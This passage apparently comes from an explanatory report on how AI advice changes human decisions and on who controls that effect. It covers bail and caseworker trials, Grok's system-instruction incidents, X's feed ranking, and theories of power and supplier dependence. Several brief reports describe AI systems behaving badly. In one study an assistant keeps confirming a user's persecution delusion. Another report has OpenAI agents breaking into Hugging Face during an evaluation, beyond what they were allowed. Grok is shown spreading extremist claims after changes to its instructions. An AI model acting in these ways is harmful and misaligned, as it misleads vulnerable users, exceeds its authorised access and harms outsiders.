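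The unit is whatever the investigator assigns to one condition or the other, such as a claim, a caseworker or an office. Suppose the agency has 40 caseworkers who each decide 250 claims, and it switches the model on for 20 of them. This experiment gives much less information than one on 10,000 independent claims, because each caseworker's strictness affects all 250 of their decisions. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of claims by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of claims per caseworker and ρ is the share of the variation in refusals that lies between caseworkers. With m = 250 and ρ = 0.05, the divisor is 13.45, so the 10,000 claims give about as much information as 743 independent ones.

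The choice of outcome limits what a trial can show, however large the trial is. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly divided 1,559 Pakistani trial judges into three groups. One group got JudgeGPT, an assistant that searches Pakistani rulings and statutes, and training in how to use it. Another got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the control group got only the general course. Judges trained to use JudgeGPT used it about four times as much as those who had it without the training. At the median district's exposure to trained users, courts resolved 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%, and appeals fell slightly. This is good evidence about how many cases the courts resolved, but it doesn't show whether JudgeGPT changed who won, because the trial measured resolved cases and appeals without estimating which rulings would have gone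 the other way.

### Net effect and changed decisions

The simplest measure is the net effect, which applies Dahl's subtraction to the rate of some outcome with and without the system. Suppose the agency's caseworkers would refuse 20% of claims unaided and 24% when they see the model's recommendation. The net effect is 4 percentage points, or 400 more refusals among 10,000 claims.

The share of decisions changed is the proportion of claims that end differently because of the model, in either direction. Suppose that 700 approvals become refusals and 300 refusals become approvals:

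| | Refused with the model | Approved with the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Refused without it** | 1,700 | 300 | 2,000 |
| **Approved without it** | 700 | 7,300 | 8,000 |
| **Total** | 2,400 | 7,600 | 10,000 |

The model has changed 1,000 decisions, or 10% of them. As a result, 700 people lost money and 300 gained it. Someone who heard only that refusals had risen by 4 points might think that 400 people had lost money.

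An ordinary trial can't fill in this table. It gives caseworkers the recommendation on a random half of the claims and withholds it on the other half, so it reveals the two totals (20% and 24%) but not which claims changed. Let *a* be the share of claims that the model turns from approval to refusal, and *b* the share that it turns from refusal to approval. The trial shows that *a* − *b* = 0.04, and the share of claims changed is *a* + *b*. If *b* is zero, *a* is 0.04 and the changed share is 4%. The largest possible *b* is 0.20, because caseworkers would have refused only 20% of claims without the model. Then *a* is 0.24 and the changed share is 44%. The two refusal rates are therefore consistent with any changed share from 4% to 44%.

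(Sampling error blurs these limits a little. With 5,000 claims in each half, the 95% confidence interval for the net effect runs from about 2.4 to 5.6 points.)

Logging what the model would have recommended on every claim, including those where the caseworker never sees it, takes little effort and narrows the range. Suppose the model recommends refusing 3,000 claims. Caseworkers would refuse 1,400 of these unaided and 2,100 after seeing the recommendation. On the other 7,000 claims, seeing the recommendation reduces refusals from 600 to 300. At least 700 decisions must have changed in the first group and at least 300 in the second, so the minimum rises from 4% to 10%. The same reasoning as before lowers the maximum to 34%. If the investigator also assumes that seeing a recommendation never moves a caseworker away from it, the answer is exactly 10%. That assumption is often reasonable, but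 it fails if some caseworkers distrust the model so much that they approve whatever it recommends refusing.

### Weight of advice

Many decisions involve a number, and then an investigator can ask how far someone moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a caseworker thinks a self-employed claimant works 40 hours a month. An AI model estimates 60, and she settles on 52. Her weight of advice is (52 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.6. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she adopted it. The weight would be above 1 if her final figure were higher than the model's, and below 0 if it were lower than her original 40.

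The measure is undefined when her first estimate equals the advice, and when the two are close, a small change can produce a large weight. If the advice is 60 hours and she moves from 59 to 62, her weight is 3, though she has changed her estimate by only three hours. Averages can also hide differences between people. A mean of 0.5 could come from an office where every caseworker splits the difference, or from one where half copy the model and half ignore it. Training might help in either office, but each would need a different course.

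For a yes-or-no decision, the nearest equivalent is how often a person who initially disagrees with the recommendation switches to it. Neither measure shows whether the change was wise.

### Choosing a design

Random assignment of claims is usually the best design for measuring the net effect. A computer decides claim by claim whether the caseworker sees the recommendation, so the two sets of claims differ only by chance. (Experiments that re-rank social media feeds randomize users in much the same way.) The main weakness of this design is that the same caseworker often handles both sets. After a few hundred recommendations, she may have learned that the model tends to recommend refusing claims with gaps in employment, and start refusing them even when she sees no recommendation. The two refusal rates then move closer together because the model's influence has spread to the comparison group.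 Randomly assigning whole caseworkers avoids most of this but provides less information, a loss represented by the divisor of 13.45.

Recording decisions before and after advice fills in the table directly. The caseworker enters a provisional decision, sees the recommendation and enters a final decision, so the agency can count 700 changes one way and 300 the other. But the provisional decision may differ from what she would have decided alone, because she might take less care over it if she knows that help is coming. She might also stick to it because she has put it on record. People also change their minds simply from looking at a file twice. To check for these effects, the agency can randomly assign one group of caseworkers to reconsider their claims without advice and another to decide once with no model. If caseworkers provisionally refuse 26% of claims and the group with no model refuses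 20%, the provisional decisions are a poor guide to what caseworkers would have done alone.

Some agencies won't withhold a model at random but will introduce it one office at a time. Suppose refusals in the first office rise from 20% to 25% after the model arrives, while refusals in an office still waiting for it rise from 20% to 21%. Something else, such as a change in the law, probably added a point everywhere, so the model's estimated effect is 5 − 1 = 4 percentage points. This works only if refusals in the two offices would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful if the first office volunteered because its backlog was unmanageable. Drawing lots to decide which offices get the model first helps with this problem. It's also safer to compare each office with those still waiting than with those that already have the model, because refusals in the earlier offices may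 still be rising as caseworkers get used to the model.

In any of these designs, timing affects what the comparison measures. Caseworkers who have used the model for years may have lost some skill at reading files, and a group that stops using it for a month won't show how the agency decided before it adopted the model.

### Bail trials: agreement and influence

The best evidence on the difference between agreement and influence comes from American courts. The Public Safety Assessment is a simple scoring system that uses a defendant's age and criminal history to rate the risk that he will miss court or commit a new crime. Local officials add rules that turn the scores into a recommendation on whether to ask for cash bail. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly gave judges the score or withheld it in hearings from 2017 to 2019. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human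 Decision-Making* (2020), an early analysis of the trial, explains that judges could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation and that they also had other information.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compares 943 cases in which judges did not see the score with 948 in which they did. Judges' decisions matched the score's recommendation in about 70% of cases without the score and 75.5% of cases with it, an increase of 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0).

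The share of defendants facing cash bail hardly changed, at 25.2% without the score and 25.6% with it. In cases where the score recommended release without cash bail, judges' use of cash bail fell from 14.9% to 11.4%. In cases where it recommended cash bail, their use of it rose from 43.3% to 51.6%. These changes almost cancelled out, so the net effect alone would not show the score's influence. By the method described for the agency, the score changed at least 5% of decisions, and possibly many more, though this estimate is subject to sampling error.

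Whether these were better decisions is harder to establish, because nobody can observe what a person given cash bail would have done if the judge had released him without it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Ben-Michael and colleagues partly solve it by using the randomisation. On average, the two groups of defendants contain the same proportion of people who would offend if released. If fewer of these people are among the defendants released in one group, more of them must have been given cash bail in that group. This makes it possible to calculate the difference between the two groups' error rates without knowing either rate. They found that the score did not significantly improve judges' accuracy, and that decisions based on the score alone would have tended to be worse than the judges' decisions.

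The same judges decided with and without the score, so some of them could have learned how it tends to rate cases. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) examines problems of this kind by adding simulated judges to the Dane County data and measuring how their biases change the estimated effect. Its figures come from simulated judges, so they can't be used to correct the original estimate.

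A second trial of the same score, in four Utah counties, found a larger effect. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses close to 5,000 first arrests in each group. Utah judges made the first decision from paper files, without a hearing, and were much harsher than the score recommended. The share of people they released without cash bail rose from 18.3% when they didn't have the score to 23.6% when they did. Cases in which a judge imposed cash bail despite a recommendation to release fell from 52.7% of the total to 46.1%. The score therefore raised the overall release rate by about 5 points in Utah, but changed it by almost nothing in Wisconsin. The effect depends on what an agency's own staff would have decided without the score, so an agency can't assume that another agency's figure applies to it just because both use the same software.

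The Utah study left out defendants with certain records from other states because the software couldn't read them. Imai and colleagues say these defendants were an unknown but not large fraction. Omissions like this matter more when they are common. If the agency's model can read only typed forms, and 4,000 of the 10,000 claims are handwritten, then a net effect of 4 points on the typed claims is 2.4 points for the agency as a whole. The problem is worse when staff choose which claims to put through the model. If they use it only for suspicious claims, those claims will be refused more often even if the model never changes anyone's mind.

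### Following advice that is wrong

Over-reliance means following advice when a person would have done better without it, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that would have helped. To measure either, researchers need to know the right answer, so they usually give people a test.

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles non-profits, who help people apply for food assistance but don't decide their claims. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. Some saw no suggestions, and the others saw chatbot suggestions that the researchers had deliberately made right or wrong. On the 35 questions for which at least one caseworker saw a wrong suggestion, caseworkers scored 38% with no suggestion, 73% with a correct one and 18.5% with a wrong one. On the easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut the score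 from 75% to about 30%.

These figures allow a rough calculation of how accurate a chatbot has to be to help. If it is right with probability *p*, a caseworker's expected score on the 35 questions is 0.73*p* + 0.185(1 − *p*). This equals the unaided 38% when *p* is about 0.36, so even a poor chatbot helps on average. On easy questions, the break-even point is about 0.81, though this is a loose estimate because only four of the 35 questions were easy. A chatbot that gets one easy question in four wrong would therefore leave caseworkers worse off on questions they could have answered themselves. The calculation assumes that people follow a bad chatbot as readily as a good one, which seems to be about right. Caseworkers said they followed roughly 70% of suggestions, with no significant difference by chatbot quality, and the correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was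 0.04.

Under-reliance was common too. On the hardest questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right still scored only 65%. An agency that told its staff to trust the chatbot more would get fewer of these errors but more errors from over-reliance. It might do better to tell them which kinds of question the chatbot gets wrong, if anyone has tested that.

In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on political persuasion, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with whether listeners thought the persuader had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). An investigator can therefore learn little about whether a system is trustworthy by asking users if they trust it.

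The caseworkers were taking a test, and the chatbot's effect could be larger or smaller in an office. The researchers asked them not to look anything up, and the caseworkers didn't have to decide what to ask the chatbot. Almost 37% failed a demanding attention check, though Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the main analysis because real caseworkers are distracted too. An official with a claimant waiting might check a surprising answer more carefully than someone taking a test, or might have no time to check it. A tool that does well in a trial also has no effect on decisions once people stop using it. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes an evaluation of a caseworker chatbot in Los Angeles that paired a randomised trial with a 14-week pilot in real work. Accuracy rose by 40% on average, but usage tended to decline during the pilot.

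### Influence that fades

Most trials measure a decision once, soon after the advice. That suits a benefit claim, which someone decides on a particular day, but it can exaggerate influence on opinions.

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in Britain. In three of them, people rated a political position from 0 to 100, talked with a persuader by text for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again. AI systems moved opinion more than anyone the researchers tested them against. They beat elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. The advantage seems to come from the quantity of information. An AI system wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human writing speed and message length,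 it did no better than debaters who had spent hours practising against it.

In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again, usually about ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable. People from the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and by then neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

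How much the fading of the effect matters depends on when people act. Someone who talks to a chatbot on the morning of an election may vote before the effect wears off. An official who changed her view of a policy in March probably has little of the effect left when she votes on it in December, unless she has kept talking to the same system. The experiments didn't test repeated conversations, and their participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers with at most £1 at stake. The experiments are strong evidence that a text conversation with an AI can move people, but weaker evidence about how much AI systems have moved any real electorate or committee.

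### Conversations with no comparison group

Researchers can also study ordinary use, where the stakes are real but nothing is randomly assigned. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Anthropic employed the first two authors, which gave the team access to data that outsiders could hardly have obtained. It also means that Anthropic was helping to assess its own product, and the team used Claude models to sort and rate the conversations.

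They looked for conversations that might leave people with false beliefs, value judgements that weren't really theirs, or actions that didn't fit their values. The most common severe risk was to users' beliefs, and it appeared in 0.076% of conversations. In one pattern, the assistant kept confirming a user's growing conviction that people were following and persecuting them. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software.

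Sharma and colleagues call these rates "potential" disempowerment, and anyone who quotes them should keep the word. A conversation in which the assistant confirms a delusion could make it worse, but the user may already have held it firmly, and without a comparison group nobody can tell how much the assistant added. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had followed, such as a user who came back regretting a message that Claude had drafted. They found signs of false beliefs taking hold in 0.048% of conversations and of regretted or mistaken actions in 0.018%. They regard these as probable underestimates, because people who regret something often don't return to say so. But the harm that conversations caused, as opposed to harm that only followed them, could be lower than these figures, since some of those users might have sent an equally bad message of their own.

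The ratings also contain errors. The model's severity rating fell within one level of a human's in over 95% of the checked examples, but the scale has only four levels, and one level separates "moderate" from "severe". A study like this is most useful for choosing what to investigate further. For example, the high rate in conversations about relationships would be a good reason to run a randomised trial on that topic.

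### What both groups share

Suppose the benefits agency's cloud host stops storing medical reports in January, so caseworkers refuse more claims for lack of evidence, whether or not they see the model's recommendation. If this adds 6 percentage points to the refusal rate everywhere, and last year's rates would have been 14% without the model and 18% with it, a trial this year finds 20% and 24%. The net effect is 4 points in both years. The host's decision has caused 600 claimants to lose their money, but the net effect doesn't show this, because subtracting one group's rate from the other's removes whatever the two have in common. A larger trial would measure the 4 points more precisely but still wouldn't reveal the host's effect.

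Real trials also leave out how much an institution depends on its AI supplier. Colorado's labour department required claims data to stay inside its own computing environment, so Magesh and colleagues used open-weight models, which an agency can run itself, instead of the most capable systems hosted by outside companies. This probably left the department less exposed to any one supplier, but comparing officials with and without the assistant shows neither that advantage nor the drawback of using less capable models. In Pakistan, JudgeGPT runs on OpenAI's GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*. The 6.3% gain would be the same whether the courts could replace GPT-4 in a week or in three years.

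Hackenburg and colleagues raise a similar possibility for politics, though they did not test it. If two rival campaigns use the best persuasive AI, neither has an advantage in access, but the firm that supplies it could decide which positions its model will argue for. A trial might show that both campaigns' messages worked without showing that there was a position neither campaign could get the model to defend.

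An experiment could detect a supplier's power only if the supplier's terms differed between the groups. For the medical reports, a researcher would have to compare agencies whose host had banned the reports with similar agencies whose host had not. Hosts are unlikely to let a researcher assign the ban to customers at random.

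## Finding out who controls the system's effect

A trial might show that the model adds a net 400 refusals a year at the benefits agency, but it wouldn't show who is responsible for them. To find out who controls this effect, an investigator has to trace the refusals back to the people who could have changed that number.

### Points of control

People can change a model's effect at several stages. The firm trains the model. Someone writes its system instructions, the standing text that a language model reads before each request. Ranking rules put claims in order, and a threshold turns a score into the word "refuse". Access terms settle who may use the model and for what, and local procedure tells caseworkers what to do with a recommendation. At the benefits agency, control might look like this:

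| Point of control | Who can change it | Who would notice | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The model firm | Perhaps nobody, unless the agency runs old files again | The firm, if it kept the old version |
| System instructions | The firm's staff, and the agency's if the contract allows | Anyone reading the outputs, if the change is crude | Whoever can edit the text, within minutes |
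| Ranking rules | The agency's software team | Claimants who wait longer, though each sees only one case | The same team, for claims still waiting |
| Thresholds | An agency manager, or the firm if it sets the default | Whoever tracks refusal rates | The manager or the firm, for future claims |
| Access terms | The model firm and the cloud host | The agency, usually at once | The firm or host, unless a court or regulator steps in |
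| Local procedure | Office managers | Caseworkers | Office managers |

An organisation chart is a poor guide to who can change something, because people sometimes have access they aren't permitted to use. Logs of who edited which setting are better evidence.

When several things change at once, the investigator can separate them by running the same files again. Suppose the firm released a new version of the model in March, and a manager lowered the threshold. The investigator runs 10,000 saved files through each combination and counts the recommendations to refuse:

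| | Old threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version** | 2,600 | 2,900 |
| **New version** | 2,650 | 3,000 |

The manager's change alone adds 300 recommendations and the firm's alone adds 50, but together they add 400. The remaining 50 appear only when both changes are in place, so either the manager or the firm could have prevented them. This test is easy to run if the contract obliges the firm to keep old versions, but impossible if the firm has deleted them. It also can't measure the effect of local procedure. If an office starts requiring a written reason for every departure from the model's recommendations, the recommendations stay the same but caseworkers follow more of them, so the investigator has to compare caseworkers' decisions.

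### Grok's instructions in 2025

Grok is a chatbot that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs on the social network X. In May 2025 it began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, including in reply to a question about a baseball player's salary (Platformer, *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*). xAI said an employee had made an unauthorised change that directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic (Newsday, 2025). It also said that the change had bypassed its code review and that the company had since reversed it (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches*, 2025). xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February (The Decoder, 2025).

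If xAI's account is right, the employee was able to change Grok's answers without authorization. xAI was responsible for the review that failed to stop this and for not fixing the weakness after February. Only xAI could fix the problem, though users could see that something was wrong. The replies stopped within a few hours, but xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day.

In July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update on the night of 7 July accidentally brought back old instructions. xAI's staff ran ablations, removing parts of the system to see what changed. They identified a line telling Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and others telling it to match the tone of a post and reply like a human. The update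 was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot.

This is much the same method as rerunning the agency's files, except that xAI was investigating itself. Outsiders would have had trouble repeating the work because, as the programmer Simon Willison pointed out, the line about political correctness does not appear in xAI's published history of instructions. Another possible cause was a change to Grok's public instructions. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that over the 4 July weekend xAI had told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. She thinks Grok's training probably contributed too. An independent investigator would have wanted to test the old lines, the new line and the underlying model separately.

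The New York Times did run an outside test of Grok's politics. Some users already thought that Grok had moved to the right, and Lucas Hansen, a programmer quoted by Fortune (2025), attributed the apparent shift to new system instructions. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* explains how the reporters checked. They put 41 political questions to Grok under the instructions that xAI had used at different times, so differences between the answers probably came from the instructions. By 11 July, more than half the answers had moved to the right, mostly on government and the economy, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, as FlowingData (2025) reports. Musk had complained that Grok was too "woke", so those leftward moves were presumably not what he wanted. xAI could change many answers at once, but with limited control over the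 direction of each one. (The test measured what Grok wrote, and nobody knows how many readers changed their minds.)

### Ranking on X

Researchers have measured how another of X's systems, the algorithm that chooses and orders posts in the main feed, affects people. In 2023, users could instead choose a chronological feed of accounts they followed. That summer, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned American users to one feed or the other for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026).

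Just under 20% of people who had been using the chronological feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching to the algorithmic feed raised that share by 5.5 percentage points. It also made people 4.7 points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans care about, such as immigration and crime, but did not detectably change which party they supported or how they felt about the other one.

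Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they keep seeing in the chronological feed. X can therefore reverse a ranking rule without reversing all its effects. Alternatively, people who had chosen the chronological feed may have been more easily influenced by the algorithm to begin with. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but could not rule out differences in personality.

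X controls the ranking, because it could have ranked posts differently. That doesn't show that anyone at X wanted the political effect. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before Musk bought the company. To show intention, an investigator would need other evidence, such as messages between the engineers and their managers. Users also had some control, because they could switch feeds, but 76% of the participants were on the algorithmic feed, which was the default.

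Outside parties can also re-rank X's feed. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that did this without X's involvement, using a browser extension that 1,256 participants installed. For a week, the extension moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes down some people's feeds and added more of them to others'. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer such posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the opposing party than a control group, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Both effects are small and only just statistically significant. Asked whether the extension had affected their experience of X, 74.2% of participants said they had noticed nothing. Users spotted Grok's off-topic replies within hours, but they probably can't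 be relied on to spot a change in ranking.

### Lazar: power over, between and through

In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) examines the power of algorithmic intermediaries, his term for systems that connect people to each other, such as social networks, online marketplaces, search engines and chatbots. For Lazar, power is roughly the ability to shape other people's prospects, options, beliefs or desires, and intermediaries affect it in three ways.

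Those who design or run an intermediary gain power over the people it connects. A marketplace can ruin a seller by ranking the seller's goods lower in search results. An intermediary also affects power between its users. If a social network rewards abusive posts, some users can drive others off it. The abuse comes from those users, even though the network's design encouraged it. Finally, power exercised through an intermediary affects society at large, because enough small changes in how people deal with each other eventually change norms and institutions. Lazar's examples include markets, education and dating.

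Lazar doesn't count tools that only help officials make decisions as intermediaries, so the benefits agency's model isn't one. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) attributes the power in such cases to the people or organisations that use the tool. But suppose the agency opened a website where claimants and their former employers could respond to each other's evidence, with a model summarising each side for the other. The agency and the model firm would gain power over both sides, because they could decide what the summaries left out. If the summaries always put the employer's version first, employers might gain power over claimants. After a few years, claimants might have learned to write in the style the model summarises best, and those who couldn't would be at a disadvantage that nobody had planned.

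Structural power is often hard to attribute to anyone. A language or a social norm limits what people can do, but nobody is in charge of it or can change it quickly. A human go-between, such as a broker, can adapt to each client but can serve only so many. Lazar argues that an algorithmic intermediary can be as pervasive as a norm and as adaptable as a broker, while one organisation can still alter it. His example is Mark Zuckerberg's decision to change Facebook's News Feed so that it spread less politically polarising material. A new law usually needs publicity, time and people willing to obey it, but this change reached Facebook's users without any action on their part. It is therefore reasonable to look for a responsible person even when an effect is as widespread as that of a law.

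Lazar calls this power structural mainly because it pervades social relations on a huge scale. The sense used for suppliers and agencies also requires a position that others have to take into account. A system that reaches millions of people who could easily do without it has structural power only in Lazar's sense.

### When the system itself exercises power

Lazar thinks some AI systems exercise power themselves. His test is whether a system makes decisions that materially affect people's prospects, options or attitudes in ways its designers and deployers could not foresee and control. Passing doesn't make a system morally responsible, and people can exercise power through it at the same time.

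His main examples are chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In the training method he describes, Anthropic gave a model a list of written principles and had it judge which of two answers fitted them better. The principles overlapped and conflicted, and none took priority, so the model did much of the interpreting. When Claude refuses a request, it removes an option from the user, and the request may be of a kind that no Anthropic employee considered.

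The test is harder to apply to ordinary errors. Suppose the agency's model misreads a handwritten 7 as a 1, so a caseworker refuses a widow's claim. The effect on her is serious, and nobody foresaw that particular mistake. But a mail-sorting machine also misreads addresses, and it would be odd to say that it exercises power over people whose letters it misdirects. The test works better if we apply it to kinds of error. The firm knew that the model would misread some handwriting, and the agency could have had someone check every handwritten date, so they had the power. The version in *Automatic Authorities* also helps, because it requires that the system could have done otherwise and was not under another agent's effective control.

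"Could not foresee" is also a stricter condition than "did not foresee". The Decoder reported that in July 2025 a new version of Grok sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions, although its system instructions didn't tell it to. According to xAI's explanation, quoted by Willison (2025), the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, so it looked for what xAI or Musk had said. xAI apparently hadn't expected this behaviour, but it could probably have discovered it by asking Grok a few political questions before release. Once it knew, it tried to correct the problem by adding a sentence to the instructions saying that answers must come from independent analysis. If that worked, Grok met Lazar's test only briefly, if at all.

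In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. This incident is a stronger candidate because the agents affected outsiders while OpenAI did not effectively control them, though people can still argue about whether OpenAI should have foreseen this. Even a system that clearly passes the test might still lack structural power, which depends on how hard it is for people to do without the system.

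### One change at 200 agencies

Suppose one firm supplies its model to 200 agencies, each of which decides 10,000 claims a year. The firm lowers the default threshold, and refusals rise by 2 percentage points everywhere. If no claims move the other way, the number of decisions changed in a year is

200 × 10,000 × 0.02 = 40,000.

Each agency sees only 200 of these. Lazar similarly argues that someone who can shift each voter by a fraction of a per cent has little power over any one of them, but may have a great deal over an evenly divided electorate.

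Suppose instead that each agency has its own tool, and that each tool is equally likely to cause 200 refusals too many or 200 too few, independently of the others. Many of these errors cancel in the national total, which has a standard deviation of 200 × √200, or about 2,800 claims. The total would usually be off by a few thousand claims at most, compared with 40,000 for the shared model.

Individual claimants don't benefit when these errors cancel out. On average, the separate tools still produce 20,000 wrongful refusals and 20,000 wrongful approvals, and a mistaken payment in one city doesn't help a person refused money in another. Using different tools helps a claimant only if she can apply to a second agency whose tool doesn't make the same mistake. But it does protect the national budget and prevent one person at one firm from moving every agency's refusals in the same direction.

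Tools from different firms may also make the same errors, because the firms can build on the same underlying model or train on the same records. If r is the correlation between the errors of any two tools, the standard deviation grows by a factor of √(1 + 199r). A correlation of only 0.1 raises it from 2,800 to about 12,900. An investigator can test for this by giving every tool the same 500 files and checking whether the tools get the same ones wrong.

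The firm is much better placed than its customers to notice what it has done. An agency that normally refuses 20% of claims decides about 833 a month, and chance alone typically moves its refusal rate by about 2 points from one month to the next. To distinguish a real 2-point increase from chance, the agency would need about four months of figures from before the change and four from after. Across all 200 agencies, chance typically moves the monthly rate by only 0.14 points, so a firm that pooled the figures would see the increase in the first month. Agencies would be sensible to pool their figures too, or to require the firm to report them.

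### When users can leave cheaply

The firm with 200 customers controls a large effect on decisions, but it lacks structural power over agencies that can replace its model quickly and cheaply, because it can't use that effect to impose worse terms on them. It can still do a lot of harm before they leave. If it lowers the threshold, and the agencies take four months to notice and two weeks to switch suppliers, the change affects about 15,000 decisions before they have all left. If switching takes eighteen months instead, and the firm refuses to restore the old threshold, the change affects about 73,000.

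The same ranking rule can also be easy for one group to avoid and hard for another. In the 2023 experiment, a reader who disliked X's algorithm could switch to the chronological feed. A news organisation couldn't switch its readers' feeds for them, and Gauthier and colleagues found that posts from news organisations appeared 58% less often in the algorithmic feed. X may have structural power over a newspaper that gets most of its readers through X, while having very little over any particular reader. A newspaper that gets hardly any readers that way can ignore the ranking.

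Switching suppliers doesn't always get the agency away from whoever made the change. Five firms might offer it rival products, each with its own threshold and system instructions, but all built on a model rented from the same developer. The agency could switch firms in two weeks to escape a bad threshold, but if the fault came from the developer's training, the new product would have it too.

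## Measuring dependence on suppliers of models, computing and data

An agency may depend on a model firm, or on the developer, cloud host or chip maker behind it. To find out how strong a hold each supplier has on the agency, an investigator needs a measure of dependence that works for any pair of organisations. Most of the measures used here are based on an idea from Richard Emerson.

### Emerson: one side's power is the other's dependence

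Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, complained that researchers ranked people by how powerful they were, as if power were a personal trait. He thought it empty to say that someone has power without adding over whom, because the same person may dominate one neighbour and defer to another. He therefore placed power in the relationship:

power of B over A = dependence of A on B

A's dependence on B rises with how much A cares about something that B can help or hinder. It falls as it becomes easier for A to get the same thing elsewhere, which depends partly on how much time and money switching takes. For example, an agency that could switch to any of five rival suppliers is still not very independent if each would need a year to install its product.

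Emerson gave the example of two children who have only each other to play with. They depend on each other equally, so they take turns. Then a third child moves in nearby and makes friends with the first but not the second. The first child now needs the second less, and Emerson predicted that the first would slowly come to dominate their games, even if none of the three understood why. Something similar could happen to the benefits agency if it was once a young model supplier's only customer. When the supplier signs up a second agency, the first agency's budget, staff and contract stay the same, but it has less power over the supplier.

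The weaker side can restore the balance by wanting the thing less, finding another source, making the stronger side value the relationship more, or reducing the stronger side's alternatives. The agency might go back to reading simple claims without the model, or pay a second firm to keep a rival model ready. It might let the supplier use the agency's name to impress other customers. Or it could join with other agencies so that the supplier has to deal with all of them or none, as workers do when they form a union.

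Emerson distinguished these steps from changes that only make a demand less painful. If the supplier raises its fee and the finance ministry covers the increase, the agency doesn't have to pay it from its own budget. But the agency needs the supplier as much as before, and the supplier can raise the fee again next year.

He stated whether each variable raises or lowers dependence, but he left the exact formula to research and denied that a theoretical concept has one proper measure. So an investigator who measures dependence in pounds or months has to defend that choice.

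### Bargaining in the laboratory

*Social Exchange Networks* (Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel, 2016) reviews experiments that tested ideas like Emerson's. Karen Cook, Emerson and two colleagues developed the standard design in 1983. They randomly assigned participants to positions in a network of five, where neighbours bargained over how to divide a fixed amount. Each participant could make only one deal per round, and two people who failed to agree got nothing. The researchers also limited what participants knew so that ideas about fairness would affect the bargaining less.

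A simple bargaining game shows why position matters. Three people sit in a row with 24 points to divide. The person in the middle can deal with either neighbour, but the neighbours can deal only with her. Whichever neighbour she turns down gets nothing, so both have a reason to offer her more than 12. Chance decides who sits in the middle, so bargaining talent can't explain why people in that seat do better on average. Yamagishi and Cook found in 1993 that people in strong positions gained more.

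In an earlier experiment from 1978, Cook and Emerson gave everyone the same number of partners and varied what the deals were worth. The gap between the central participant and the others almost disappeared when all deals were equally valuable, but persisted when deals with the central participant were worth more. Counting an agency's possible suppliers is therefore not enough to measure its dependence. If three firms offer a model but only one of the models can read handwriting, the other two are weak alternatives for an agency with many handwritten claims.

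Cook and Mary Gillmore later let two weak participants combine against a strong one. The weak participants often did so, and more often when the imbalance was greater. The pair then divided the profits almost equally with the strong participant. This is encouraging for agencies considering buying together, though agencies, unlike the laboratory participants, have different budgets and deadlines.

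The experiments support the direction of Emerson's theory more strongly than they support any particular formula. When David Willer and Pamela Emanuelson compared ten theories in 2008, a later version of power-dependence theory came ninth at predicting results. Most of the experiments also used binding agreements. *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange* reports an experiment in which people did each other favours without knowing whether they would get anything back. The researchers expected people to use their power less in that setting, and the results partly supported this. A supplier's renewal offer is a negotiation, but daily dealings between its engineers and the agency's can look more like an exchange of favours, so the supplier may use its power less there.

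### Recording dependence layer by layer

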